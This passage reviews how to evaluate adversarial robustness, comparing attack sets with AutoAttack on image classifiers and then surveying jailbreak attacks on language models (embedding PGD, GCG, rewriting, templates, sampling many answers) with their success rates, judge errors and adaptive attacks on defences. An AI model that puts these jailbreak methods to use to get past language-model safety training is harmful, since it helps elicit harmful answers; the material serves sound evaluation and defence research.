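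A division chosen this way might suit only the models used to build it, so Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 models (12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet) and tested them on 13 others (eight and five), using 1,000 images for each model. The average optimality scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points out of 100, so the division carried over well to similar models.

### Comparison with AutoAttack over the whole curve

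AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the average optimality scores for the 13 test models, out of 100.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Set with 4,000 queries | Set with 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

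With 12,000 queries, the sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ0, for which AutoAttack has no version, the largest set scored between 98.1 and 99.8. Tripling the number of queries raised the average by 1.1 points under ℓ1 but by only 0.3 under ℓ∞, where the smallest set was already close to the best known result.

The straight lines may make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is, because a line between two points lies above the true curve where that curve falls steeply and then flattens out.

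The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the queries well. The pool includes attacks that AutoAttack lacks, and it might have done nearly as well with the queries split equally.

### Comparison at AutoAttack's usual perturbation sizes

A comparison at AutoAttack's usual ε favours AutoAttack, because the greedy rule is designed to do well over the whole curve, not just at that ε. The table shows how the 12,000-query sets did on the 13 test models.

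| Norm | Usual ε, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Lower than AutoAttack | Equal | Higher | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 and 40 | 9 models | 1 | 3 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 and 3 | 12 models | 1 | 0 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 and 4/255 | 1 model | 4 | 8 | −0.2 points |

The new set of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2, ten under ℓ1 and five under ℓ∞. Four of the five ℓ∞ results were ties, including one on a model that both AutoAttack and the new set fooled on every image.

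The largest improvement was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2. The model's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, but the new set broke 48 more of the 1,000 images and lowered it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack's figure was at least 4.8 points too high. The new set had already lowered it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries.

AutoAttack may be much more accurate when a model faces the kind of change it was trained to resist. All 12 models on which the new set won under ℓ2 were trained against ℓ∞ changes instead. Four of the 17 models used to build the sets were trained against ℓ2 changes. On three of these, the 12,000-query set only matched AutoAttack's result under ℓ2, and on the fourth it was 0.1 points worse. The advantage under ℓ2 is therefore better evidence about testing models outside their training conditions than about AutoAttack's usual use.

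AutoAttack never used more than 7,566 queries per image on average, while the largest set always uses 12,000. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was usually more accurate at the standard ε, even with fewer queries. One possible reason is that the 12,000-query ℓ∞ set uses only 100 queries for targeted runs, which account for much of AutoAttack's success.

Under ℓ2, however, the new method's advantage doesn't depend on extra queries. On seven of the eight CIFAR-10 test models, AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 queries per image. The smallest set used 4,000 and still gave a lower estimate on all seven, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the ImageNet model with the largest improvement, AutoAttack used 2,204 queries per image because it broke most images early and stopped attacking them. The new sets keep attacking broken images to look for smaller changes. A tester interested in only one ε could stop attacking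 each image once a change fell within it, which would save many queries on such a model.

The new method needs far fewer queries than AutoAttack to produce a whole curve. If about half the images survive on average, AutoAttack needs roughly 5,000 queries per image at each ε, or 50,000 for ten points on the curve. The largest set produces the whole curve with 12,000. That figure excludes the queries used to run the full pool on the 17 models, but other testers can reuse the published sets without repeating those runs.

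The pool's main weakness is that it contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't give a faithful estimate for a defence that masks its gradients or contains parts without a useful derivative. AutoAttack uses Square as a safeguard in such cases. Square could be added to the pool because the greedy rule needs only the distance that each attack finds, but it would need a minimum-norm version to provide that distance.

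### Comparing models by their curves

A full curve of robust accuracy against ε is useful partly because the ranking of two models can change as ε grows. Under ℓ2 attacks at ε = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together has 58.9%. At larger ε, the second model has the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its curve is slightly larger.

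Such crossings are common enough to affect rankings. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε and ranked models by AutoAttack's results, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing an ε by comparing the area under each model's curve with that of an imaginary best defence. For each image, this defence withstands the largest change that any tested model withstands. They produced one ranking for each combination of norm and data set, and six of the eight were the same with 4,000 queries as with 12,000. The smallest set may therefore be enough to rank models even when its estimates of robust accuracy are slightly too high. But a model's rank depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

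### Rejecting a model early

The sets also let a tester reject a new model before using the full computing budget. Suppose model A has already been through the 12,000-query test. The tester first gives model B only 4,000 queries, on the same images and under the same norm. If B's curve is already below A's at every ε, the tester can skip the remaining 8,000 queries, because they can only lower B's curve further.

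Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 8/255, model B's robust accuracy was 36.0% after 4,000 queries, while model A's was 66.7% after 12,000. B's robust accuracy was also lower at every other ε, so the tester could stop attacking B after 4,000 queries and save two-thirds of its query budget.

They conclude that B is less robust than A at every perturbation size, but the rule guarantees only that B would still score lower than A if both models went through the full 12,000-query test. A's curve, like B's, is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower it below B's. For example, if the test puts A at 50% and B at 45%, A's true robust accuracy could be 40% and B's 44%. Such a reversal is much less likely with a gap of 30 points than with a gap of five, unless A masks its gradients.

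The same reasoning applies to AutoAttack at a single ε. If the first of its four attacks puts a new model's robust accuracy below that of a fully tested rival, the tester can skip the other three. The rule saves no computation when the new model is still above its rival at some ε. The tester then has to continue to 8,000 or 12,000 queries, and the curves of two closely matched models may still cross at the end.

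## Does the same trade-off hold for language models?

The trade-off holds when an attack can change a language model's internal representations directly. A single gradient step is fast but fails on most of the inputs where ten steps succeed. When an attack can change only the text, longer runs still find more failures, but slow gradient-based attacks often miss failures that gradient-free methods find with less compute.

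### What changes with text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can only swap a token for another token, not adjust it slightly as it could a pixel value. Testers also rarely limit how much of the text an attack may change, so the perturbation size ε has no natural counterpart. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, instead records an attack's effort as queries, running time and floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are the individual calculations a computer carries out.

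The number of queries alone is a poor measure here because the compute per query varies so much. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a forward pass over L tokens takes 2NL FLOPs on a model with N parameters, and that a backward pass takes twice as many. For 100 tokens, a forward pass takes about 1.4 trillion FLOPs on a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.1 trillion on one with 0.5 billion.

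Success is also harder to define. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Most attacks on language models try to get an answer to a request that the model should refuse, and the answer then has to be checked to see whether it really complies. Another language model, called a judge, usually does this.

### Changing the embeddings

FGSM and PGD work on embeddings just as they do on pixels, and ε limits how much the embeddings can change. The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so someone who can only type into a chatbot can't use these attacks. A developer with full access to the model can still use them for testing or adversarial training.

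Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify measured the trade-off in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026). They attacked three open models with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, excluding any that a model already answered without an attack. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Attack | Success rate | Attempts per second | Successes per second |
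|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 16.5% | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 32.4% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |

PGD with ten steps has 2.8 times FGSM's success rate, but FGSM produces more successes per second. Each PGD attempt takes ten times as long, so PGD would need ten times FGSM's success rate to produce as many successes per second.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. FGSM produces more adversarial examples per hour, so it suits someone who needs many for training and has plenty of requests to try. A tester has a fixed set of requests. Out of 1,000, FGSM would break 126 in about three minutes, and running it again would break no more. Ten steps of PGD would break 356 in about 33 minutes. A tester who used only FGSM would overestimate the share of requests that withstand attack by at least 23 percentage points, more than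 twice the gap between FGSM and PGD on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Success rate and successes per second don't always rank the attacks in opposite orders. On Llama-2-7B, two steps of PGD succeeded on 39.3% of the requests and FGSM on 18.6%. PGD also had slightly more successes per second (1.44 compared with 1.37), although that difference is within the margin of error. The times cover only the search for a change to the embeddings. Including the time to generate and judge the answer would narrow the relative difference in speed.

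### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues also made the fast attacks faster by removing the backward pass. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Their method stops the forward pass at an intermediate layer and estimates the gradient from the hidden state h with a linear formula:

predicted gradient = A·h + b

They find A and b by computing real gradients on a set of training requests and fitting the formula to those gradients. The attack then takes its usual step, using the predicted gradient instead of the real one.

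The idea comes from a theory of networks with infinitely wide layers. In that setting, and under further assumptions, the hidden state and the gradient jointly follow a normal distribution, and the best possible prediction of one from the other is linear. For a single hidden value H and a single gradient entry G, it is

mean of G + (covariance of G and H / variance of H) · (H − mean of H)

Real language models don't meet these conditions, so the theory motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

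On Qwen3-4B, FGSM with predicted gradients made 60.5 attempts per second instead of 5.1. Its success rate fell by almost half, but it still had more than six times as many successes per second. The table compares the two versions of FGSM on HarmBench and on 50 requests per model from JailbreakBench, a similar collection.

| Model and requests | Success rate, exact | Success rate, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
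|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 24.5% | 11.6% | 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 22.0% | 4.0% | 1.65 | 3.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The fast version could give misleading results in a test. On JailbreakBench, none of the six attacks with predicted gradients succeeded on any request to Qwen3-4B, while ten steps of ordinary PGD succeeded on 30%. Taking more steps didn't help on HarmBench, where the success rate of PGD with predicted gradients was 6.5% after two steps, 6.5% after five and 3.9% after ten. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors in the predicted gradients accumulate from step to step.

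A more accurate prediction doesn't always make a better attack. A separate test on Qwen2.5-3B used the ℓ2 version of FGSM, which moves in proportion to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and exact gradients averaged 0.39, so if the model were linear, a step in the predicted direction would achieve 39% of the best possible gain. Yet the attack succeeded on 12.6% of HarmBench requests with the predicted gradient and 6.1% with the exact one. A predictor fitted to JailbreakBench was less accurate on HarmBench, with a cosine of 0.33, but attacks using it succeeded on 20.7% of requests. One possible reason is that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to a full-length step, as Tramèr and colleagues found for images. But the result depends on the settings. In the main experiment, the same attack did worse with the predicted gradient than with the exact one.

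Fitting the formula took 159 to 260 seconds in this test, and the method saved that much time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked requests, depending on the data. HarmBench's test set has 320 requests, so a single run through it would take longer with the predictor than without it. The method makes more sense for producing adversarial examples in bulk. Even then, a change to the model may require a new fit. In adversarial training, where the model keeps changing, refitting could take up much of the time saved.

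### Changing the text

The best-known gradient-based attack on text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to the request and changes them one at a time to reduce a loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer in a chosen way.

Like FGSM, GCG uses the gradient to make a linear estimate of how a change will affect the loss. The estimate is inexact because replacing a token moves its embedding all the way to another token's. If the current token has embedding a, a possible replacement has embedding v, and g is the gradient of the loss at a, the estimated change in the loss is (v − a)·g. With a = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and g = (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is −0.7, so the swap looks promising. GCG shortlists the swaps with the best estimates, tests a sample of them with forward passes, and keeps the one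 with the lowest actual loss.

Researchers also use this search for other purposes. *ADAPT* (2026), which is about finding text that activates particular features inside a model, explains that the search assumes the gradient predicts the effect of a swap well enough to narrow the options.

The forward passes make GCG slow, but they also protect it from bad gradients. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's gradients with predictions, its HarmBench success rate went from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 5.0% to 4.4% on Qwen3-4B, all within the margin of error. Successes per second roughly doubled on the first two models. An attack on embeddings lacks this protection, which may be why poor predictions hurt it more.

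The doubling in speed that Ciosek and colleagues measured is surprisingly large. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' version of GCG, each step tests 128 swaps, and they count the gradient as equivalent to three more forward passes. By that count, removing the gradient would save only about 2% of the search's computation. The doubling probably depends on the software and hardware.

The experiments didn't include a version of GCG with randomly chosen swaps in place of the gradient-based shortlist, so they don't show how much the gradient contributes. Random strings with no search succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B.

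### Comparisons at equal computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two attacks that use no gradients. In one, another language model rewrites the request after each failure. The other puts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack ran for up to ten steps. The table shows how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests, averaged per request in trillions of FLOPs, and its success rate after ten steps.

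| Model | Cost, GCG | Cost, rewriting | Cost, templates | Success, GCG | Success, rewriting | Success, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

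On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 18 times as much computation as the templates to reach the halfway point, and ended with a lower success rate. A tester who used only GCG on Qwen3-4B would conclude that the model withstands 64% of the requests, but rewriting shows that it withstands at most 2%, if the judge is right. The choice of attack also affects which model looks safer. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B look less robust under GCG but more robust under rewriting.

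Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, so these results understate what it can do. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran it for up to 128 steps on language models trained to classify text, such as emails that may be spam. The success rate rose smoothly with computation on both undefended and adversarially trained models, so short runs miss breakable inputs on language models too. An attack succeeds in these tasks when the model gives the wrong label, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

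But a longer run doesn't always succeed more often than an attack that needs less computation. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on ten models, each to its own stopping point, and counted the FLOPs. A random search, which tries token changes at random and keeps those that lower the loss, succeeded on 89% of the requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG. It also needed the least computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 97% and 10%. The random search also puts the request into a hand-written template, which may account for much of its lead, so the comparison doesn't prove that gradients are useless.

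Rewriting beat GCG on four of the five models in the table above and tied with it on the fifth, but in Boreiko and colleagues' study it succeeded on only 13% of the requests, less than half of GCG's rate. They gave every model safety instructions and used different models, judges and stopping rules. The ranking of these attacks evidently doesn't carry over from one test to another.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) argue in *TROPT* that clear progress is lacking because each new search method comes with its own models, settings and losses. They compared 14 methods for searching over text, giving each the same amount of computation, and found that some little-used ones outperform the current defaults.

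### Asking for more than one answer

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same text can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Many tests generate only one answer, after the search has finished. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that one GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 extra answers. The table gives GCG's success rates, where a request counts as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. Two of the models have additional defences: circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful answers, and training to refuse even after starting to comply.

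| Model | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Five attack steps and 50 answers take about as much computation as generating 510 answers, while 250 steps and one answer take about as much as generating 23,000. The first combination uses about 45 times less computation, yet its success rate is at least as high on all four models. Across several attacks, Beyer and colleagues report gains of up to 37 points with the same amount of computation.

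A long search still matters on a hardened model. On the Llama 2 model, using 50 answers instead of one helped little after five steps, but after 250 steps it raised the success rate from 4% to 52% for 0.2% more computation. The number of answers can also change which model looks more robust. After 250 steps, Gemma 3 1B looks more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer but less robust with 50.

### When a success may be false

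More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand, and their judge was right about 92% of them. It missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly counted 4% of the other answers as successes. If a model gives 50 harmless answers and the errors are independent, a judge with that 4% error rate has an 87% chance of counting at least one as a success.

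*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined only answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on 1,437 of 6,642, or 22%. (The paper says 78%, but its counts and chart of the ratings fit 22%.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This is compatible with Boreiko and colleagues' 92%, because answers that one judge has flagged include many that are hard to classify. But Beyer and colleagues used the same judge and threshold as *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so false successes may account for part of their gain from sampling.

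*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If an attack appears to succeed on 80% of requests but only 60% of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 48%. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. That attack tries many random variations of each request and keeps any answer that the judge flags.

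If the judge can make mistakes, running more attacks and collecting more answers can push the estimate of robustness below the true value, which can't happen with an image classifier.

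## Which attack suits which kind of test?

A fast attack can refute a claim of robustness but can't support one. A model whose accuracy falls to 20% under an attack with two queries per image has a robust accuracy of at most 20%, whatever later tests find. If the same attack leaves accuracy at 80%, the true value could still be zero.

The choice of attack therefore depends on what the tester will conclude if the attack fails. Someone looking for a weak defence can start with a fast attack, because they conclude nothing from a failure. But a published robustness figure counts every image on which the attack fails as robust, so it requires a more reliable attack. The table applies this to image classifiers.

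| Purpose | Suitable attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in a test | FGSM and PGD on about 100 images, including runs with no limit on ε | The tester knows what the results should look like |
| Watching robustness during training | PGD with 10 to 20 steps on a fixed set of images | The test runs many times, and only sudden changes matter |
| Rejecting a weak defence | The cheapest attack first, then stronger ones | One successful attack settles the matter |
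| Ranking models | AutoAttack at one ε, or a set of minimum-norm attacks for the whole curve | An attack that works less well on some models can reverse their order |
| Publishing a robustness figure | AutoAttack, plus an attack designed for the defence if it has unusual parts | Readers will take the figure for the true value |
| Producing adversarial examples for training | FGSM from a random start, or PGD with up to 10 steps | Speed matters more than breaking every image |

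Even a short test adds noticeable computation when it is repeated during training. One round of FGSM training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 200,000 passes, two per image for the attack and two for updating the weights. Testing 1,000 images with ten steps of PGD adds 20,000 passes, or 10%. AutoAttack would take about 5 million passes on the same images if the model still classified half of them correctly, equivalent to 25 rounds of training.

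A ten-step attack usually, but not always, reveals the collapse that can occur in FGSM training, so the final model needs a stronger test. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. Even if that attack was once the strongest available, it may not be the strongest against a model trained to resist it.

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of adversarial examples and can tolerate some failures, but the attack must work reasonably well on the model being trained. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The paper attributes this to training attacks that didn't reliably find adversarial examples on the defended model.

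Refuting a claim takes few images as well as few queries. Suppose a defence's developers report a robust accuracy of 60%, and a fast attack reduces it to 30% on a random sample of 100 images. The standard error is about five points, far smaller than the 30-point gap. But the attack must keep to the norm and ε that the developers specified. Carlini and colleagues consider it useful to know that a model fails under other kinds of change, but they don't count this as breaking the defence.

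Ranking models needs a more thorough attack, because a weak one overestimates the robustness of some models more than others. With undefended models, however, a strong attack can leave little to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers using FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. But under weaker attacks, a model may rank highly because its gradients are hard for the attack to use rather than because its adversarial examples are further away. Using a smaller ε or comparing median distances from a minimum-norm attack would also separate the models, without weakening the attack.

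### What running a cheap attack first saves

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, a quick attack that takes 40 queries per image and a thorough one that always takes 4,000. The thorough attack alone would need 4 million queries. If the quick attack runs first, the thorough one has to run only on the images where the quick one failed.

| Images the quick attack breaks | Queries, quick attack | Queries, thorough attack | Total | Saving |
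|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.04 million | 49% |
| 100 | 40,000 | 3,600,000 | 3.64 million | 9% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 3,960,000 | 4 million | 0% |

If the quick attack takes c queries and breaks a share s of the images, and the thorough attack takes C queries, the average per image is

c + (1 − s) · C

The quick attack saves more computation than it uses if s is greater than c/C, which is 1% here. It also can't make the estimate less reliable, because an image that it breaks would count as broken whatever the thorough attack did.

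The same formula shows whether adding a third attack between the two would save queries. Nine targeted runs of 20 steps take 360 queries per image, so they must break more than 9% of the images that reach them. If 500 images survive the quick attack and the targeted runs break 40 of them, the runs use 180,000 queries to save 160,000, so the tester should go straight to the thorough attack.

Running a fast attack first saves much less if the thorough attack already stops early on easy images, as AutoAttack does. If 500 of 1,000 images survive AutoAttack, first running a 40-query attack that breaks the other 500 would reduce the total number of queries by only about 1%.

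A quick first attack doesn't help a tester who wants the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because the sets of minimum-norm attacks built by Scionis and colleagues would still have to look for smaller changes to the images that the first attack had broken.

### Checks that reveal a failing attack

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, include these checks:

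- **Steps:** An iterated attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack.
- **Perturbation size:** A larger ε should never lower the success rate, because it still permits every smaller change.
- **No limit:** With no limit on ε, the attack should succeed on every image. Under ℓ∞, a limit of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image plain grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing.
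- **Convergence:** Accuracy should stop falling as the tester adds steps.
- **Gradients:** A gradient-based attack should succeed more often than random noise or an attack without gradients. If some images break only without gradients, the tester should find out why.

A failed check can result from a programming error or from steps that are too long. Either way, the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

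Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues say their full checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect some useless defences to pass all of it. A model trained with SSAT, for example, would pass the convergence check under PGD despite doing much worse under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence, varies the number of attack steps from 1 to 200 and reports each part of AutoAttack separately. Accuracy was highest under Square, which uses no gradients, as expected for a model with usable gradients. These separate results are more informative than a flat curve from one attack.

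A more direct check is to run the attack on a model known to be vulnerable. This could be the same network without its defence or, if the defence is random, the same network with the random choices fixed. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is little evidence that the defence works.

Checking for gradient problems before the main run can save computation. Pintor and colleagues recommend looking for missing or noisy gradients on a small sample first, since either would make the whole run useless. Problems that appear only during the run, such as an unfinished search, require rerunning the attack on just the affected images.

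### The DeepSec benchmark

DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, was presented at a leading security conference in 2019. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) found errors in it that simple checks would have exposed.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DeepSec reported success rates of 30.4% for FGSM, 75.6% for the basic iterative method and 82.4% for PGD. This ranking is plausible, so comparing the one-step and iterated attacks would not have revealed a problem. But earlier work had reported 100% for the iterated attacks, and Carlini's version of FGSM reached 66% on DeepSec's model. Chance is unlikely to explain the FGSM gap. DeepSec's FGSM code averaged 32.7% over 16 runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean.

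The check on perturbation size would have revealed another fault. In one DeepSec table, an attacker on MNIST succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2, even though a limit of 0.6 lets an attacker turn any image grey and even partly redraw it as a different one.

DeepSec tested defences in a way that revealed little about how well they worked. It computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, so it measured only whether the examples transferred to those models. It then averaged the results over different attacks and norms, although a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked best.

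Another comparison tested two attacks on different sets of images. A one-step attack fooled an adversarially trained model on 39% of 134 images (about 52), while its iterated version fooled it on 16.3% of 1,000 images (163). The 134 were only those images on which the one-step attack had already fooled the undefended model.

These errors affected DeepSec's conclusions about defences. It ranked a weak form of adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier results. Carlini suggests that this may be due to faults in DeepSec's version of PGD training, including training for 20 rounds when the original method needed 83. He examined four of the platform's attacks and one of its defences, and found a significant flaw in each. Comparing all five with the correct public versions that already existed would have revealed the problems.

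### When no standard attack is enough

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack isn't adaptive, because it runs the same way on every model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that its creators, Croce and Hein, describe it as complementary to adaptive attacks. The paper examines Sabre, a defence whose developers claimed robustness to adaptive attacks when they had found only that AutoAttack succeeded no more often than PGD.

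A standard attack may even optimise the wrong objective. Some defences add dummy classes to a model's output, and a high score for one of them doesn't count as a real error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that AutoAttack and the Carlini and Wagner attack push images towards these classes because they are the easiest wrong answers to reach. The attack appears to succeed, but the defence still gives the right answer. More queries wouldn't help unless the tester also changed the loss.

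Other defences need a different way of computing the gradient. Diffusion purification involves randomness and uses an image-generating model to remove possible adversarial changes before classification. Since AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests them with 200 steps of PGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. That takes about 8,000 passes per image, each through both the purifier and the classifier.

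A defence can mask its gradients without any randomness or obviously unusual parts. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with extra layers in front, all ordinary and differentiable. These models kept about 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks could break them completely.

By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences tested them with attacks meant to be adaptive, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 of these defences, all from leading conferences, and brought the accuracy of each well below the reported figure. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences.

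Their procedure starts with reading the defence's paper and code for clues to why existing attacks fail. The tester then writes a loss that avoids the problem, chooses how to optimise it, and revises both after each failed attempt. The loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates an image closer to causing a real error. If it isn't, even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the defence.

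One useful way to test a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples is to pick an ordinary image from another class and change the input until an inner layer of the network responds to both images in much the same way. A detector that relies on such responses then has little to distinguish the two.

### A defence that passed AutoAttack

A case from 2024 shows how much an adaptive attack can change the result. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them using several layers of the network. An operation called CrossMax combines the layers' scores and is meant to stop any one layer or class from dominating. The defence's developers reported that it was highly robust under AutoAttack, even without adversarial training.

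Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. The PGD rows below add one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
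| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, up to 400 steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of the last attack and an adapted APGD, image by image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack with about 1,000 queries per image, roughly a tenth of what AutoAttack normally uses on an image that survives the attack. Zhang and colleagues think the many steps helped with the randomness. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the search, then testing the images on the full defence. The last set of changes took far more computation. With 400 steps and 100 gradients per step, it would need about 80,000 queries per image.

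These figures come from only 100 images, so the final CIFAR-10 result has a standard error of about three points from the choice of images, which is small compared with the 51-point difference from AutoAttack.

Two earlier warning signs were available. The loss surface was full of sharp spikes, and the original attack failed a test with a known answer. The test involves replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should succeed on every image, but the original succeeded on only 60%. The defence had seemed trustworthy partly because changes aimed at a class such as "cat" produced recognisable cat-like features, as they often do in robust models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can have this property with very little robustness.

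They also had to correct their own first attack. It ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the end of the previous one, so the total change could be up to ten times the permitted size. An attack with this kind of bug can make a model look less robust than it is. To prevent this, the revised PGD code saves the final images, and a separate program compares them with the originals and runs them through the complete defence.

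Testers also need to take care when using AutoAttack on a simplified copy of a defence. Pintor and colleagues point out that if AutoAttack fails on the copy, it returns the original image. The tester therefore never gets to try a changed image that nearly fooled the copy and might have fooled the real defence.

AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues argued nobody could automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce adversarial images when given a defence's paper and code. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In the conference version later that year, a group of agents broke 37% of them, along with 87% of simpler defences written as exercises. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so the current share is probably higher.

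### What to report

A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the details of the attack behind it. A useful report states the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm, ε, number of images and accuracy without an attack | They define what the figure measures and how precise it is |
| Attack, library and version | The same attack can perform very differently in another library |
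| Loss | On some defences, changing it moves the result by tens of points |
| Steps, step size, restarts and target classes | Each can determine whether the search finds an adversarial example |
| Gradients averaged per step, for a random defence | Too few leave the attack following noise |
| Queries per image and running time | The number of steps leaves out restarts and other repeated work |
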